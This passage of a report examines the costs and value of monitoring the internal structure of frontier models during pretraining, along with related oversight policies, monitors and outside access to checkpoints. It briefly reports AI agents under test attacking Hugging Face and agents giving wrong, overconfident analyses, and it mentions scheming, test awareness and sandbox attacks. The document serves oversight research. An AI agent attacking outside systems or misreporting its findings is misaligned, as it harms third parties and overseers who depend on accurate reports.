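Splitting the weights across GPUs is the easier problem. Kalra and colleagues note that the search for critical sharpness uses the same basic operations as ordinary distributed training. The LLC sampler needs more care, because GPUs that hold copies of the same weight must add identical noise or the copies will stop matching. Timaeus, which had sampled models with billions of parameters, acknowledged in early 2025 that it had not established whether the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions.

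The experts create a problem that dense models don't have. Suppose the router sends each token to the eight highest-scoring experts, and the eighth and ninth scores are 0.101 and 0.100. A tiny change in the weights can swap these two experts, which makes the loss on that token jump. The gradient doesn't capture such jumps because it is computed with the choice of experts held fixed. The theory behind the LLC assumes a loss without jumps. A search for critical sharpness could also stop at a rise in loss caused mostly by rerouted tokens rather than curvature.

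Uneven use of the experts could distort the LLC too. If an expert receives almost none of the tokens in the probe data, changes to its weights hardly affect the loss, so those weights add little to the estimate. A growing imbalance like the one in 801-30B might therefore make the model appear to be getting simpler. Researchers could keep each token's experts fixed during sampling, but that would measure a different loss. A sensible first step would be to train a small mixture of experts in which induction heads form at a known time and check which version of the estimate detects them.

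### Engineers, GPUs and readers

Two engineers each spending six months building and running the system would cost $500,000, assuming $500,000 a year per engineer. With the monitoring computation and a year's storage of the weights, the total would be about $1.1 million, or 7% of the price of the training computation. The monitoring computation would account for only an eighth of the $1.1 million.

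The GPUs also have to be free at the right time. The probe set needs about 32 of them to hold the model, and the LLC sampler needs about 192. Reserving all 224 for the 87 days of training would add 11% to the run's GPU-hours, although they would be busy only a few percent of the time. If the developers took these GPUs from the 2,000 used for training, the run would last 98 days instead of 87. Sharing a pool of machines with other projects would avoid most of this waste, but an urgent LLC estimate might have to wait.

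Someone also has to interpret the results. *No Second Run* describes a run that produced more metrics, settings and evaluations than any team could read. The most typical waste was reinvestigating a question because nobody had connected it with an answer found weeks earlier. The 801-30B developers gave AI agents access to a shared record that included failed explanations and the reasons for rejecting them.

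Agents can also mislead the people who rely on them. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers used other agents to analyse the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of those researchers, wrote that the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident". His agents were reading records of behaviour rather than training curves, but if an agent invented a plausible cause for a bend in the LLC curve, the error would be at least as hard to catch, because people have so little experience of what such a bend means.

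### Who may see the checkpoints

Outside researchers have produced much of the work on developmental stages, but they rarely get access to frontier checkpoints. Even a loss curve is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* but acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

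In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations access to some of its internal resources, including model checkpoints, training data and source code, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi gives more detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, will get selected checkpoints. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, and one of its main objectives is "training run monitoring".

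Goodfire's work is the closest of these to structural monitoring, though "training run" could mean reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Under these terms, an outsider who found a stage boundary might be able to announce it but not publish the curve that shows it. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

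Giving outsiders the files would not be enough either, because many groups couldn't run the model. In describing its external testing, OpenAI explains that it once asked outside experts to review its methods because repeating the experiments required infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside major developers. An LLC estimate on the example model would be hard to repeat for the same reason, since it needs well over 100 GPUs. A practical arrangement would be for developers to run the outsiders' code and return only the statistics.

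### No agreed action at a boundary

Structural monitoring lacks an equivalent of the system OpenAI uses to monitor reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the alert concerns a critical security boundary and they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false.

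This system adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it monitors. The 0.83% above is a share of a different total, but the 20% shows that a developer who knows how to respond to an alarm will accept a much larger overhead for a monitor.

The classifiers take the model's internal state as input, so they are partly a structural tool. But they use it to detect unwanted actions, such as unauthorized access, rather than to track how the model's organization changes over training. They would also have little to detect in pretraining, where the model predicts text and takes no actions. OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on internal use of its models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs because it considered them the highest-risk work.

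A bend in an LLC curve has no comparable rule attached to it. The staff who saw it could investigate, but they couldn't say whether the change was good or bad. A developer could still agree on inexpensive responses before the run starts:

1. Keep all recovery checkpoints from around the suspected boundary.
2. Repeat the measurement on the second sample of probe data and with different sampler settings.
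3. If the boundary survives, test the newest checkpoint for dangerous abilities and give it light fine-tuning.
4. Pause training only if those tests find something.

With such a rule, a false alarm would cost a few thousand dollars and take some staff time. But the decision to pause would depend entirely on behavioural tests, and the structural statistic would only affect when those tests happened.

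### What developers and regulators require during training

Developers' safety policies already provide for tests before a model is finished. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these policies, finds that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after deployment.

In these policies, the trigger is usually a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

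Legal duties seem to apply to intermediate checkpoints even less often, at least as one developer interprets them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. It applies the company's risk assessment to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to those deployed internally. A checkpoint halfway through pretraining is normally not deployed at all. The legal texts and the EU's code of practice may require more.

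In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines. One is to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Another is to use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes that contain models during training. This use of intermediate checkpoints tests the sandbox but does not measure how the model changed.

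OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes requirements for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and for a safety review before each new stage of development. One check concerns how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, and wants third parties to examine intermediate checkpoints as standard practice. Its proposal covers post-training, which comes after pretraining.

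These provisions concern what the model can do, how it behaves, or whether the controls around it work. None of them calls for a response to changes in the model's internal structure during pretraining.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal comes closest to a trigger within pretraining. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of held-out text:

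| Loss | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further abilities |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. These loss values come from different finished models, but a run that ends at 0.70 also passes through 0.80, so its intermediate checkpoints offer the first opportunity to test for abilities that appear in between. The OPT results suggest that checkpoints in the same model family with the same loss have similar average abilities, though loss may not predict particular abilities.

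New models may also cross these levels faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one, so a single run is more likely to cross several levels.

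Loss has known weaknesses as a shared limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that loss ignores what a model gains after pretraining, and that developers' figures are hard to compare because their tokenizers and data differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids the tokenizer problem because the tokenizer and test text stay the same.

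### Is monitoring cheap insurance?

One argument for structural monitoring is that a frontier run happens only once and problems found late are expensive. Marin's developers suspected a poor shuffle and repeated about 16% of the training they had done by then. A repeat of that size in the example run would cost $2.7 million. The full monitoring programme, at $1.1 million, would pay for itself if it prevented one such repeat in every two or three runs. Delaying the finished model would probably cost the developer even more than the GPU time.

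The average score of 801-30B at 1 trillion tokens rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run, after a series of repairs, several of them prompted by internal metrics. But the developers changed the data and training recipe at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from monitoring.

Kalra and colleagues could measure how sharpness changed in OLMo-2 without access to the original run because Ai2 had kept its checkpoints. Archiving the weights also lets a developer apply methods that don't exist yet to recover information that would be lost if the weights were deleted.

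The opposing view is that loss, benchmarks and fault telemetry already provide every signal that developers act on. Marin's developers acted on loss, gradient norms and update sizes, and the 801-30B team's clearest internal warning came from expert loads. Steerling-8B's developers saw one of their purpose-built interpretability metrics worsen but let the run finish. In Wang's experiment, activation statistics detected damage earlier than the loss in only one of nine runs. Nobody has yet reported an LLC estimate or a crosscoder changing a decision during pretraining.

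Money spent on structural statistics could also go to better behavioural tests. The $140,000 that the schedule costs would pay for light fine-tuning of about 26 checkpoints. In 801-30B, light fine-tuning revealed progress that the ordinary benchmarks had missed. Pachocki admitted that loss did not show which abilities were coming. That is a real gap in the opposing view, but structural statistics have not filled it either.

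On present evidence, the insurance argument is stronger than the opposing view for the archive, but weaker for decisions made during a run. A developer could reasonably collect telemetry for every layer, compute the probe-set losses at every checkpoint and keep the weights. Together these would take about 0.5% of training compute plus storage. Critical sharpness would be the first item to cut, because it takes nearly a quarter of the schedule's computation and largely follows the learning rate, which the developers already know. The LLC and crosscoders belong in the research budget for now. The team should write down beforehand what it would do in response to each result, so that after several runs it can count how many decisions the results changed.
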